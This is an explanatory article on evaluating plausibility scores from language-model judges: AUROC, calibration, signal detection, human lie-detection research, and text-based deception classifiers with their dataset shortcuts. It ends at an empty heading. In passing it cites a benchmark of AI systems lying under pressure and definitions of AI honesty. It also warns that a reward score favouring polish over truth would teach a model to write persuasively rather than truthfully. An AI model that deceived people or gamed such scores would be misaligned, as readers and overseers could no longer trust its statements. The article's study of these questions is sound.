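# Can a language model's plausibility judgment tell confident falsehoods from confident truths?

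## What a plausibility judgment is and how its accuracy is measured

A plausibility judgment is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, based on the text of the claim and on what the reader already knows. People make such judgments whenever they read something they cannot check. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will make them too on request, usually as a number: a plausibility score. Companies and researchers use these scores to screen claims and grade answers, so it matters whether the high scores go to true statements or merely to well-written ones. The hard case is a pair like this:

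> The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent.
>
> The US poverty rate in 2020 was 16.4 percent.

The first sentence is true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use it as a sample fact in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether AI systems lie under pressure. The second sentence differs from it by one digit.

A reader who can't look up the figure has to rely on what they already know, because the two sentences are equally long and sound equally confident. Neither offers any evidence, and "according to the Census Bureau" could be added to either. Some readers will remember the figure. Others might work it out from related facts, such as that about 37 million of some 330 million Americans were poor that year. That is roughly 11 percent, while the false figure would require 54 million.

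A reader can therefore tell this pair apart only by knowing the subject. Most real texts offer other clues. The false claim may be clumsy, or a careful writer may have hedged the true one, and then a score can separate the two without any knowledge of the subject.

### Truth, honesty and plausibility

Three questions about a statement are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether its author believes it, and whether it sounds believable. Lying concerns what the author believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false, although some dictionaries require it to be.

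The encyclopedia's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so to mislead the guards he says Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta's lie is true, and the guards arrest Gris.

The reverse, a sincere statement that is false, is more common. A clerk who misreads a table and reports a poverty rate of 16.4 percent is sincere but wrong, and the false figure sounds no less believable than the truth. Believability is also separate from both truth and sincerity. "A day on Venus lasts longer than a year on Venus" sounds like a mistake, but it is correct. A child who has homework and says "I didn't get any homework today" is lying even if the listener doesn't believe it.

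A plausibility score is at best evidence about whether a claim is true. Even when a claim deserves a low score, its author may sincerely believe it. Research on human lie detection, in which people do little better than chance, mostly concerns whether someone is lying, so its results need some care when applied to judging whether claims are true.

When the author is itself a language model, the second question may have no answer. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI speech, calls it unclear what beliefs, if any, the systems of its day had. It defines three properties as implications:

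- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest or undeluded. Ibbieta lied about where Gris was, but his own belief was also wrong, and his statement turned out to be true.

*Truthful AI* avoids the trouble with belief by redefining an AI's lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Ren and colleagues keep the concept of belief and define it, for practical purposes, as the answer a model gives to a neutral question, without pressure to mislead, provided the answer stays consistent when they ask again. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief. This definition makes honesty measurable,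 but anyone who thinks belief requires more than consistency will regard it as a stand-in.

### Where the scores are used

The most direct use is screening. A platform or newsroom can score claims with a judge model (the language model that reads and scores a text) and pass the doubtful ones to a human. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), for example, uses a model's confidence to check facts. Researchers also have judge models grade other models' answers, and they filter training data by confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that badly scaled confidence biases the resulting rankings and selects the wrong data. Accuracy probably matters most when a score serves as the reward in training, because a score that favours polish over truth will teach the model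 to favour polish too.

### Ranking true claims above false ones

Discrimination is how well a score ranks true claims above false ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that win. That paper, like most of the literature, is about a model's confidence in its own predictions, but the formula is the same for claims that somebody else wrote:

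$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $x^{+}$ is a randomly chosen true claim, and $x^{-}$ is a randomly chosen false one. A tie counts as half a win.

Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each true claim with each false one gives nine pairs. The true claim at 0.9 scores higher than all three false ones, and the other two true claims each score higher than two, so AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Below 0.5, false claims tend to score higher than true ones.

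The curve in the name comes from moving a cut-off along the scale. With the cut-off at 0.5, the judge model in this example accepts two of the three true claims (a hit rate of 0.67) and one of the three false ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.33). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off gives the curve, and the area under it is again 7/9.

AUROC compares every true claim in the pool with every false one, so it differs from the share of matched pairs a model orders correctly. For example, a model might score a matched pair about poverty at 0.9 (true) and 0.8 (false), and a pair about Venus at 0.3 (true) and 0.2 (false). It has ordered both pairs correctly, but its AUROC over the four claims is only 0.75, because the false claim about poverty outscores the true one about Venus. A model that gives low scores to all claims on some topics will have a lower AUROC for this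 reason, even if it separates true claims from false ones within each topic.

AUROC also doesn't depend on why one claim scored higher than another. If a test took its true claims from an encyclopedia and its false ones from spam, a score based only on spelling could reach a high AUROC. A fair test therefore has to hold style constant.

### Whether the numbers mean what they say

Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if, among all the claims that receive a score of 0.7, 70 percent are true, and likewise for every other value. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

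$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$, acc is the share of those claims that are true, conf is their average score, and $N$ is the total number of claims.

In a hypothetical test, judge model A scores 100 claims, 55 of which are true. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 45 of those (75 percent) are true. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.2, and 10 of those (25 percent) are true. The gaps between the score and the fraction of true claims are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

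The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A's Brier score is 0.20, and lower is better. A true claim that scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a false claim that scored 0.9 adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the Brier score sharply. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that exaggerating confidence makes it worse on average. For claims that are true 70 percent of the time, a score of 0.7 adds 0.21 on average and a score of 0.9 adds 0.25.

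Two more judge models score the same 100 claims. Model B assigns 0.55 to every claim. Model C assigns 0.95 to every true claim and 0.90 to every false one.

| Judge model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.9 or 0.2, with some mistakes | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B: 0.55 for every claim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C: 0.95 if true, 0.90 if false | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, since 55 percent of the claims are true, but it is useless for telling one claim from another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy every time. Model C separates true claims from false ones perfectly, but it is so poorly calibrated that anyone who trusted its numbers would believe every falsehood in the set. C also has a worse Brier score than B, even though that score reflects ranking as well as calibration.

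C is still the better model. Given a sample of claims known to be true or false, someone could set the cut-off at 0.92, or relabel 0.95 as 1 and 0.90 as 0, and C would make no errors. Relabelling B's scores would not make them separate true claims from false ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) draws the same practical distinction between a model that discriminates well but reports confidence badly, which needs recalibration, and one that cannot discriminate, which needs better training data or a better design.

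C also shows a weakness of ECE. The 0.43 in the table assumes that 0.90 and 0.95 fall into different bins. If they fall into the same bin, ECE drops to 0.38, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Truth bias and d′

With a cut-off of 0.5, model C would call all 100 claims true. Psychologists use the term "truth bias" for this kind of tendency to answer "true" regardless of the facts. It raises a judge's accuracy on true statements and lowers it on false ones. Suppose a judge who cannot tell truths from falsehoods sees ten of each and calls 14 of the 20 statements true. On average, that judge will be right about seven of the truths and three of the falsehoods. A test containing only truths would show 70 percent accuracy, even though the judge has no ability to tell the two apart.

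Signal detection theory separates a judge's leaning toward one answer from its ability to tell true claims from false ones. It measures that ability with d′ ("dee prime"), the gap between the average scores of true and false claims, in standard deviations. If true claims average 70 on a hundred-point scale, false claims average 60, and each group has a standard deviation of 10, d′ is 1. With a standard deviation of 20, the same ten-point gap gives a d′ of 0.5.

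A judge who only says "true" or "false" provides no scores to average, but the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are enough:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two invented participants in a memory test, and the example applies directly to judging claims. The first participant accepts 84 percent of the genuine items and 16 percent of the others, and is right 84 percent of the time. The second accepts 98 percent and 50 percent, and is right 74 percent of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they tell the items apart about equally well. Their accuracy differs because the second says yes more readily.

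If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ converts to AUROC, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) show in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. AUROC is the chance that the difference between two random scores is positive. The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because the difference between two independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) converts d′ into the percentage of pairs judged correctly: a d′ of 1 corresponds to 76 percent, 1.5 to 86 percent, 2 to 92 percent and 3 to 98 percent.

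When the bell-curve assumption fails, d′ varies with the judge's leaning, which it was supposed to exclude. Scores that cluster on a few round numbers would fit the assumption badly. AUROC does not need this assumption, so it is the safer choice for most judge models.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of claims in a collection that are true. Test designers often set it at half. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, a quiz for people, uses equal numbers of real and fake headlines, although its designers acknowledge that people ordinarily see more real news than fake.

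When a filter flags 80 percent of false claims and 20 percent of true ones, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of the claims are true. If half of 1,000 claims are true, it flags 400 false claims and 100 true ones, so four in five flags are correct. If 900 are true, it flags 80 false claims and 180 true ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC of the underlying score are the same in both cases. AUROC doesn't change because it compares one true claim with one false one at a time, whatever the proportion of each.

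Calibration is more sensitive to a change in the share of true claims. Scoring every claim 0.55 is perfectly calibrated for a collection in which 55 percent of the claims are true, but badly calibrated for one in which 90 percent are. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide for the second collection, because a judge that called every claim true would be right 90 percent of the time.

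## How well people detect lies, and why they do little better than chance

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers record short statements, some true and some deliberately false, and other volunteers judge which speakers are lying. The judges have no polygraph or special training, and they can't check the statements. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

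### Mostly truth bias

The judges did much better on truths than on lies. They classified 61 percent of the truths correctly but only 47 percent of the lies. In other words, they called 61 percent of the truths truthful (the hit rate) and 53 percent of the lies truthful (the false-alarm rate), which gives:

$$d' = z(0.61) - z(0.53) \approx 0.28 - 0.08 = 0.20$$

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

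A randomly chosen truth would seem more honest than a randomly chosen lie about 56 times in 100. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′ separately for each group of judges and got an average of 0.24, which raises AUROC only to 0.57.

The judges called about 57 percent of the statements truthful. People who said "truthful" that often but had no ability to detect lies would correctly judge about 57 percent of the truths and 43 percent of the lies. The judges did four points better on each. The 14-point gap in accuracy between truths and lies therefore comes from truth bias, while the ability to tell them apart adds about four points to both figures.

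Adults show nearly the same pattern when they judge children. *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* pools 45 experiments with 7,893 adult judges and reports an average accuracy of 54 percent, with 63.8 percent on truths and 47.5 percent on lies.

Expertise doesn't seem to help much either. When police officers, psychiatrists, job interviewers and other presumed experts judged the same statements as ordinary people, Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53), so groups evidently differ more in how suspicious they are than in how well they tell lies from truths. Researchers occasionally report accuracy of about 70 percent, but on small tests, where a few lucky guesses make a large difference.

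### Bad judges or faint cues?

One explanation for the poor results is that people may be looking for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about lying in 51 of them was that it is linked to gaze, but eye contact has no measurable relation to lying.

The other explanation is that liars behave much like people telling the truth, so even a judge who knew what to look for would often fail. *Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis of 1,338 estimates covering 158 possible cues, supports this. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling, but many of the cues had little or no connection with lying.

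To find out which explanation matters more, Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the cues that go with being judged a liar to those that go with actually lying. Some of their correlations are below. A minus sign means the feature goes with honesty.

| Feature | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
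| Ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Logically structured | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |

People don't judge lies quite the way they say they do. Gaze aversion matters less to their verdicts than plausibility or detail, neither of which features much in the popular stereotype of a liar. The cues they treat as suspicious are, on the whole, the right ones. Across 57 cues, the correlations with people's verdicts and the correlations with actual lying themselves correlate at 0.59. In studies that measured both on the same speakers, the figure is 0.72. The judges' main error is to treat cues as stronger signs of lying than they are. The average cue has a correlation of about 0.25 with their verdicts and only 0.09 with lying.

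Competence is an exception. It has the strongest relation to being believed of anything in the table, but almost none to telling the truth. The figure for truth-telling rests on only three studies with 90 speakers, so it could be wrong, but it suggests that believability may not separate truths from well-presented lies.

Plausibility is little better as a cue, since its correlation with truthfulness is 0.11. If half the statements are lies, and plausibility ratings follow bell curves of equal width for lies and truths, judging by plausibility alone would be at most 54 percent accurate. Human judges are about that accurate. Under the same assumptions, judging by detail, which has a correlation of 0.20, would allow about 58 percent accuracy.

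#### The lens model

Judges can combine cues, so a table of single cues doesn't settle the matter. Hartwig and Bond therefore used a lens model, a method that grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on how people judge things they can't observe directly. A doctor estimating the chance of cancer from a patient's symptoms is in this position, and so is someone trying to spot a liar. The model splits accuracy into three parts:

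$$r_{\text{acc}} = R_{\text{lie}} \times R_{\text{judged}} \times G$$

$$0.21 \approx 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the facts. $R_{\text{lie}}$ measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from several cues, and $R_{\text{judged}}$ measures how well a second formula can predict the verdicts from cues. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. If judges relied on the wrong cues, $G$ would be low.

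The match between the cues people use to judge whether someone is lying and the cues that actually indicate lying is 0.93, which is high. Even a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. Accuracy is limited more by how little information liars' behaviour contains. Behaviour predicts lying at only 0.36, while the corresponding figure averages 0.80 in 249 studies of other kinds of judgment.

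The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure $G$ directly. They calculated it from the other three figures, assuming that the two formulas' errors are unrelated. If the errors are related to the degree usual in other fields, $G$ falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The 0.21 also doesn't quite suit the calculation, because Bond and DePaulo scaled it by how much judges differ from one another, not by how much statements do. Neither problem affects the 0.36 or the direct comparisons of cues.

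Weak cues only partly explain people's poor accuracy. With equal numbers of truths and lies, and the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to about 65 percent accuracy. A formula given measurements of the cues could therefore beat the 54 percent that people achieve. People fail to use some of the available information, perhaps because they weigh the cues inconsistently, but even an ideal judge of the same behaviour would be wrong about a third of the time.

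Even that ceiling may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias and small, underpowered studies have greatly inflated many of the published effect sizes for cues to lying. If so, the true ceiling is lower, and there is a stronger case that people detect lies poorly because the cues are weak.

### Why confidence doesn't help

People's confidence in their judgments about lies is almost unrelated to their accuracy, so keeping only the confident judgments would do little to improve accuracy. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, pooled 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, not significantly different from zero. Judges were more confident when they thought a message was truthful, whether or not it was.

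People's weak ability to tell lies from truths helps explain the first result. With a d′ of 0.2 and equal numbers of truths and lies, a statement that seems one standard deviation more honest than the midpoint has only a 55 percent chance of being true. At two standard deviations, the chance is 60 percent. Even a judge who knew exactly how reliable their impressions were would therefore rarely have good reason to be confident. Some link between confidence and accuracy should appear where people distinguish lies from truths well, and the meta-analysis of adults judging children did find a small positive one.

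But the second result matters for anyone using human ratings to screen claims. A high-confidence "true" partly reflects how easy the judge found the statement to believe, and a skilled liar can make a false statement easy to believe.

### The truth default

Levine, a communication researcher, has proposed truth-default theory to explain why people lean towards belief. According to the theory, people normally assume that others are honest without considering the alternative. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with what they already know. Because most communication is honest, this habit usually serves them well, but it also leaves them open to the occasional lie.

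The bias produces what Levine calls the veracity effect: accuracy depends on whether the statement is a truth or a lie. Hee Sun Park came up with the idea as a master's student, and it implies that an average over truths and lies can mislead. The overall accuracy depends on the mixture:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times 0.61 + (1-p) \times 0.47$$

Here $p$ is the share of statements that are true, and the other two numbers are Bond and DePaulo's. Most laboratories set $p$ at one half, which gives an accuracy of 54 percent. Accuracy rises to about 60 percent if 90 percent of statements are true and falls to 48 percent if only 10 percent are.

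Few conversations are half lies, so it is reasonable to criticise the famous 54 percent as an estimate of how often people are right in daily life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) addresses this criticism by reanalysing Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias and the effects of testing people on equal numbers of lies and truths.

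Changing the proportion of lies doesn't make anyone better at telling them from truths, so the AUROC stays at 0.56. If 90 percent of statements were true, only about one in eight of these judges' accusations would be correct. They would be right far more often if they believed every statement, which is a fairly good argument for believing people by default.

Laboratory experiments may also distort the truth bias, because asking judges for a verdict on every statement makes them consider whether it is a lie when they might not otherwise have done so. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that their truth-bias figure may understate how readily people believe each other outside the laboratory. If so, people in daily life would catch even fewer lies as they hear them, but would also wrongly doubt fewer truths.

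The same habit extends to written sources. Levine's *Automated Trust* (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI, misinformation and fact-checking, and opens with students who used hallucinated references to works that don't exist. A made-up reference looks like any other, so a reader has no particular reason to doubt it until they try to find the work.

### When people do better

The strongest evidence that people can do better at detecting lies comes from changing the task. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. When asked how they discovered a lie, they usually describe physical evidence or information from someone else, and they often discovered it days, weeks or months after it was told. Bond and DePaulo point out that the standard experiment removes these sources.

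In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, every participant touched a briefcase, but only the liars then stole a wallet from it. In one version, the interviewer began by revealing that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase. Innocent and guilty suspects both gave sensible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers couldn't tell the true denials from the false ones.

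In the other version, the interviewer kept quiet about the fingerprints and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase. Many of the liars said they had been nowhere near it. Their stories were now implausible to anyone who knew about the fingerprints, but a stranger reading "I never went near the briefcase" would have no reason to doubt it.

So plausibility was a useful cue only when the judge had relevant knowledge that the liar was unaware of. Liars who knew what the judge knew fitted their stories to the evidence.

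Other interviewing methods try to make lying harder. Asking suspects to tell their story in reverse order adds to the effort liars already make to keep an invented story straight. In one experiment, this made the signs of lying more pronounced and observers more accurate. Interviewers can also use memory aids to draw out more details, which should come more easily to someone who was there. They may also press for checkable details, such as who else was in the room, because a liar takes a risk by supplying them.

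A simpler proposal requires nothing different of the speaker and has the judge ignore almost every cue. By contrast, an American airport programme that spent about $900 million on screening passengers by observation trained staff to look for 92 cues. In a series of experiments published in 2023, psychologists asked some participants to judge honesty however they liked and told others to consider only how detailed each account was. The first group performed at chance, while those who rated detail could tell lies from truths.

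This is probably the best evidence that people fail to use information they already have. It fits the table above, where detail is more strongly related to lying than most of the features people notice. But the table's correlation of 0.20 allows only about 58 percent accuracy, and *Lessons From Pinocchio* gives reason to think that published cue sizes tend to be too high. The method would be reliable only in settings where detail is a much better guide than it is on average. Liars can also add details once they learn that judges are counting them.

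### From spoken lies to written claims

In experiments that compared media, judges who read transcripts detected lies about as well as those who heard the speaker or watched a full recording, and better than those who watched silent video. In Bond and DePaulo's wider comparison, judges of silent video were right 50.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The little information judges get about whether a speaker is lying seems to come mostly from the words.

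Written words are usually easier to control than speech, because a writer can plan, reread and revise, and can cut the hesitations and contradictions that make a speaker sound doubtful. Judges in lie-detection experiments found planned messages harder to classify than unplanned ones, and were more inclined to believe the planned ones. The reader of a stranger's post has also never seen how that person normally writes. In the experiments, judges with some previous exposure to a speaker were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for judges with none.

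The research applies less well to false claims that aren't lies. Most explanations of the cues to lying depend on its effects on the speaker, who has to invent things and may worry about being caught. A clerk who misreads a table and reports the wrong poverty rate does neither. The clerk's sentence should therefore contain fewer cues that it is false than a lie would, and a reader who relied on such cues would probably do even worse than the judges in the laboratory.

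Experimenters typically ask people to lie about their own opinions or about events they took part in, and a stranger can't know whether someone really likes a film. Readers of factual claims often have some relevant knowledge, and many know, for example, roughly how many Americans are poor. The judges' 54 percent accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well readers will judge claims about the world, particularly on familiar subjects.

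Detail is also a less useful guide for such claims. Truthful accounts of personal experience tend to be more detailed because the speaker has a memory to draw on, but "11.4 percent" and "16.4 percent" are equally detailed. Someone reading a published sentence also can't question the writer or ask for the story in reverse order. Readers can still compare the claim with what they know independently, which is the role the fingerprints played in the briefcase experiment.

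## Classifiers and language models that look for lies in wording

A computer can count things that no reader would notice, such as how often a writer uses the word "but", and it weighs them the same way every time. Human judges seem to do neither, which may be part of why they catch fewer lies than the cues make possible. For more than twenty years, researchers have trained programs to separate honest texts from dishonest ones, and more recently they have asked language models whether a writer is lying.

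The trained programs detect lies better than people do, and a few reach close to 90 percent accuracy. But they do well mainly on texts like those they were trained on. When the same people argue both sides of a question with equal conviction, the programs perform at about chance.

### How a trained classifier works

To train a text classifier to detect lies, researchers collect texts from people who were lying and people who weren't, and label each one. A program turns each text into numbers, and a learning algorithm finds the weights for those numbers that best separate the two groups. The classifier then applies the same weights to new texts and labels a text a lie if the result passes a cut-off.

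In the simplest classifiers, the numbers are word counts. The usual tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories such as self-references, negative emotions and motion. Take the sentence "I went to the lake with my sister, but we left early." Two of its twelve words, "I" and "my", refer to the writer alone (17 percent). One, "but", is an exclusive word (8 percent), the kind that separates one thing from another. Logistic regression, a common learning algorithm, combines such numbers as follows:

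$$\Pr(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots$$

The $x$ values are the percentages and the $w$ values are the weights. With invented weights of 0.6 for the constant term, −0.05 for self-references and −0.10 for exclusive words, $u$ is 0.6 − 0.85 − 0.8 = −1.05, which gives a 26 percent chance that the sentence is a lie. A text with neither kind of word would have a 65 percent chance of being a lie.

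Newer classifiers use features learned by a neural network instead of a dictionary. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, trained one on 4,542 short accounts of real and imagined memorable experiences. It classified 505 new accounts with 78 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.86, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent on accounts that people or a language model had rewritten to mislead it.

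Neither method checks a claim against the facts. A classifier that counts words would give a sentence the same score whether the sentence put the poverty rate at 11.4 percent or 16.4 percent. It can detect lies only if lying changes how people write.

### The early successes

Inventing a story takes effort, so a liar might write more simply, and might avoid "I" to keep some distance from the lie. Newman and colleagues tested these ideas in *Lying Words* (2003) and found that liars referred to themselves less and used fewer exclusive words, but used more words for motion and negative emotion. Their program classified 67 percent of texts correctly when the texts shared a topic and 61 percent overall.

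In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott and colleagues reported the result that made the field look most promising. They paid online workers to invent hotel reviews and trained a classifier to tell the invented reviews from real ones. The classifier was right almost 90 percent of the time.

Single cues are much weaker than that figure suggests. Hauch and colleagues pooled the studies of computer-counted cues in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (2015). They found that liars used somewhat more negative emotion words and fewer sensory ones, but did not sound more uncertain. The typical difference was small. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, put it at 0.26 standard deviations and convert it to accuracy with a formula that assumes equal numbers of truths and lies:

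$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.26}{2}\right) \approx 55.2\%$$

That is about one point better than an unaided human judge. Most classifiers do better by combining cues. Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent on balanced data, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.82 if the scores for lies and for truths follow bell curves of equal width.

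More powerful methods have barely raised that figure. In the same analysis, replacing word counts with the numerical representations that neural networks use added 1.5 percentage points. Language models fine-tuned for the task beat simple statistical methods by 3.5 points, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse. Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, since trained people who score statements by hand for detail and other features also reach about 70 percent. Some classifiers score far above the average, which raises the question of what they have learned.

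### Shortcuts in the data

The hotel reviews have a serious flaw because the honest ones came from the travel site TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The two groups of writers had different motives and spent different amounts of time, so a classifier could tell their reviews apart without learning anything about lying.

These reviews have also had an outsized influence, because a quarter of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues examined used them. Only 24 percent of classifiers in the field were tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on, and testing on new data lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points on average. Some fell to chance, such as classifiers trained on false opinions and tested on false statements of intention.

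The labels that mark statements as true or false are often uncertain. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) gathers 41 public collections with 387,995 statements. For 22 of the collections, researchers asked people to lie or tell the truth and had no way to check whether each statement followed the instruction. People asked to invent an experience often borrow from a real one, so a statement labeled false may be partly true.

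Fact-checking researchers ran into a similar problem. A popular training set, FEVER, consists of claims that paid workers wrote from Wikipedia articles and then altered to make some of them false. A system is supposed to compare each claim with evidence from Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster and colleagues found that a classifier given only the claim did almost as well as the best systems given both the claim and the evidence.

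The classifier needed little factual knowledge, because workers often made a claim false by negating it, which made phrases like "did not" a strong hint. Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which each claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it. A claim's wording no longer helped predict the right answer, and the accuracy of systems trained on FEVER dropped sharply.

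A judge model that scores plausibility without looking anything up receives only the claim, as the claim-only classifier does. High accuracy on a dataset like FEVER may therefore come from knowledge of the subject or from patterns in how paid workers write false sentences.

A second paper by Schuster and colleagues, *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020), removed the difference in style by having a language model write both the true and the false text. The model's style was much the same in both, so detectors could tell that a machine had written something but not whether it was true. Some fake-news detectors had relied on recognising machine-written text, on the assumption that honest text came from people. That assumption mostly held in 2020, when few honest writers used language models, but it no longer does.

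### The DeFaBel corpora

The obvious remedy for the hotel-review problem is to have the same people write both the honest and the dishonest texts, on the same topic and for the same purpose. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, did this in three collections called DeFaBel. In DeFaBel, a text counts as deceptive if its author argues for a claim they don't believe, whether or not the claim is true.

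The study took its topics from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It used the 30 on which volunteers disagreed most, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion and whether camels store water or fat in their humps.

In the first collection, German speakers wrote an argument for a statement they had been given and then said whether they believed it. The resulting 1,031 texts were unbalanced, with about 62 percent deceptive. Writing an argument can also change the writer's mind, so the belief reported afterwards may not be the one the person started with.

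The second and third collections, one in German and one in English, fixed both problems. Each participant:

1. saw ten statements and picked the one they believed most strongly;
2. confirmed the belief and gave reasons for it;
3. wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order.

Velutharambath and colleagues promised writers a bonus for convincing arguments and told them the texts would appear in a public forum. After removing invalid responses, the researchers had 968 German texts and 804 English ones, half of them deceptive. Each writer produced one deceptive and one non-deceptive text on the same topic, so the texts are close to matched pairs.

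#### What happened to the cues

They measured about 60 features of each text, including most of the cues that earlier researchers had linked to lying, and correlated each one with whether the author was being deceptive. None of the correlations was statistically significant in any of the three collections, and the largest were about 0.09.

They did the same for four older English datasets. In Cross-Cultural and DecOp, people gave true and false opinions on issues such as abortion and euthanasia. In Intention, they described real or invented plans for the coming week, and in Open-Domain they wrote single true or false sentences about anything they liked. Here are some of the results, with a plus sign for features that go with honesty and an asterisk for significant correlations:

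| Feature | Cross-Cultural | DecOp | Intention | Open-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.22* | 0.25* | 0.11* | −0.02 |
| LIWC "authenticity" score | 0.28* | 0.22* | −0.04 | −0.04* |
| References to self | 0.17* | 0.15* | 0.09* | −0.04 |
| Words like "should" and "would" | −0.06 | −0.09* | 0.12* | 0.01 |

The cues in the two opinion datasets resemble each other, as expected from such similar tasks, but they don't carry over reliably to the other two datasets. Words like "should" indicate lying in some datasets and truth in others. LIWC's authenticity score is meant to measure how honest a text sounds, but in two of the four datasets the liars scored very slightly higher than the truth-tellers.

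#### What happened to the classifiers

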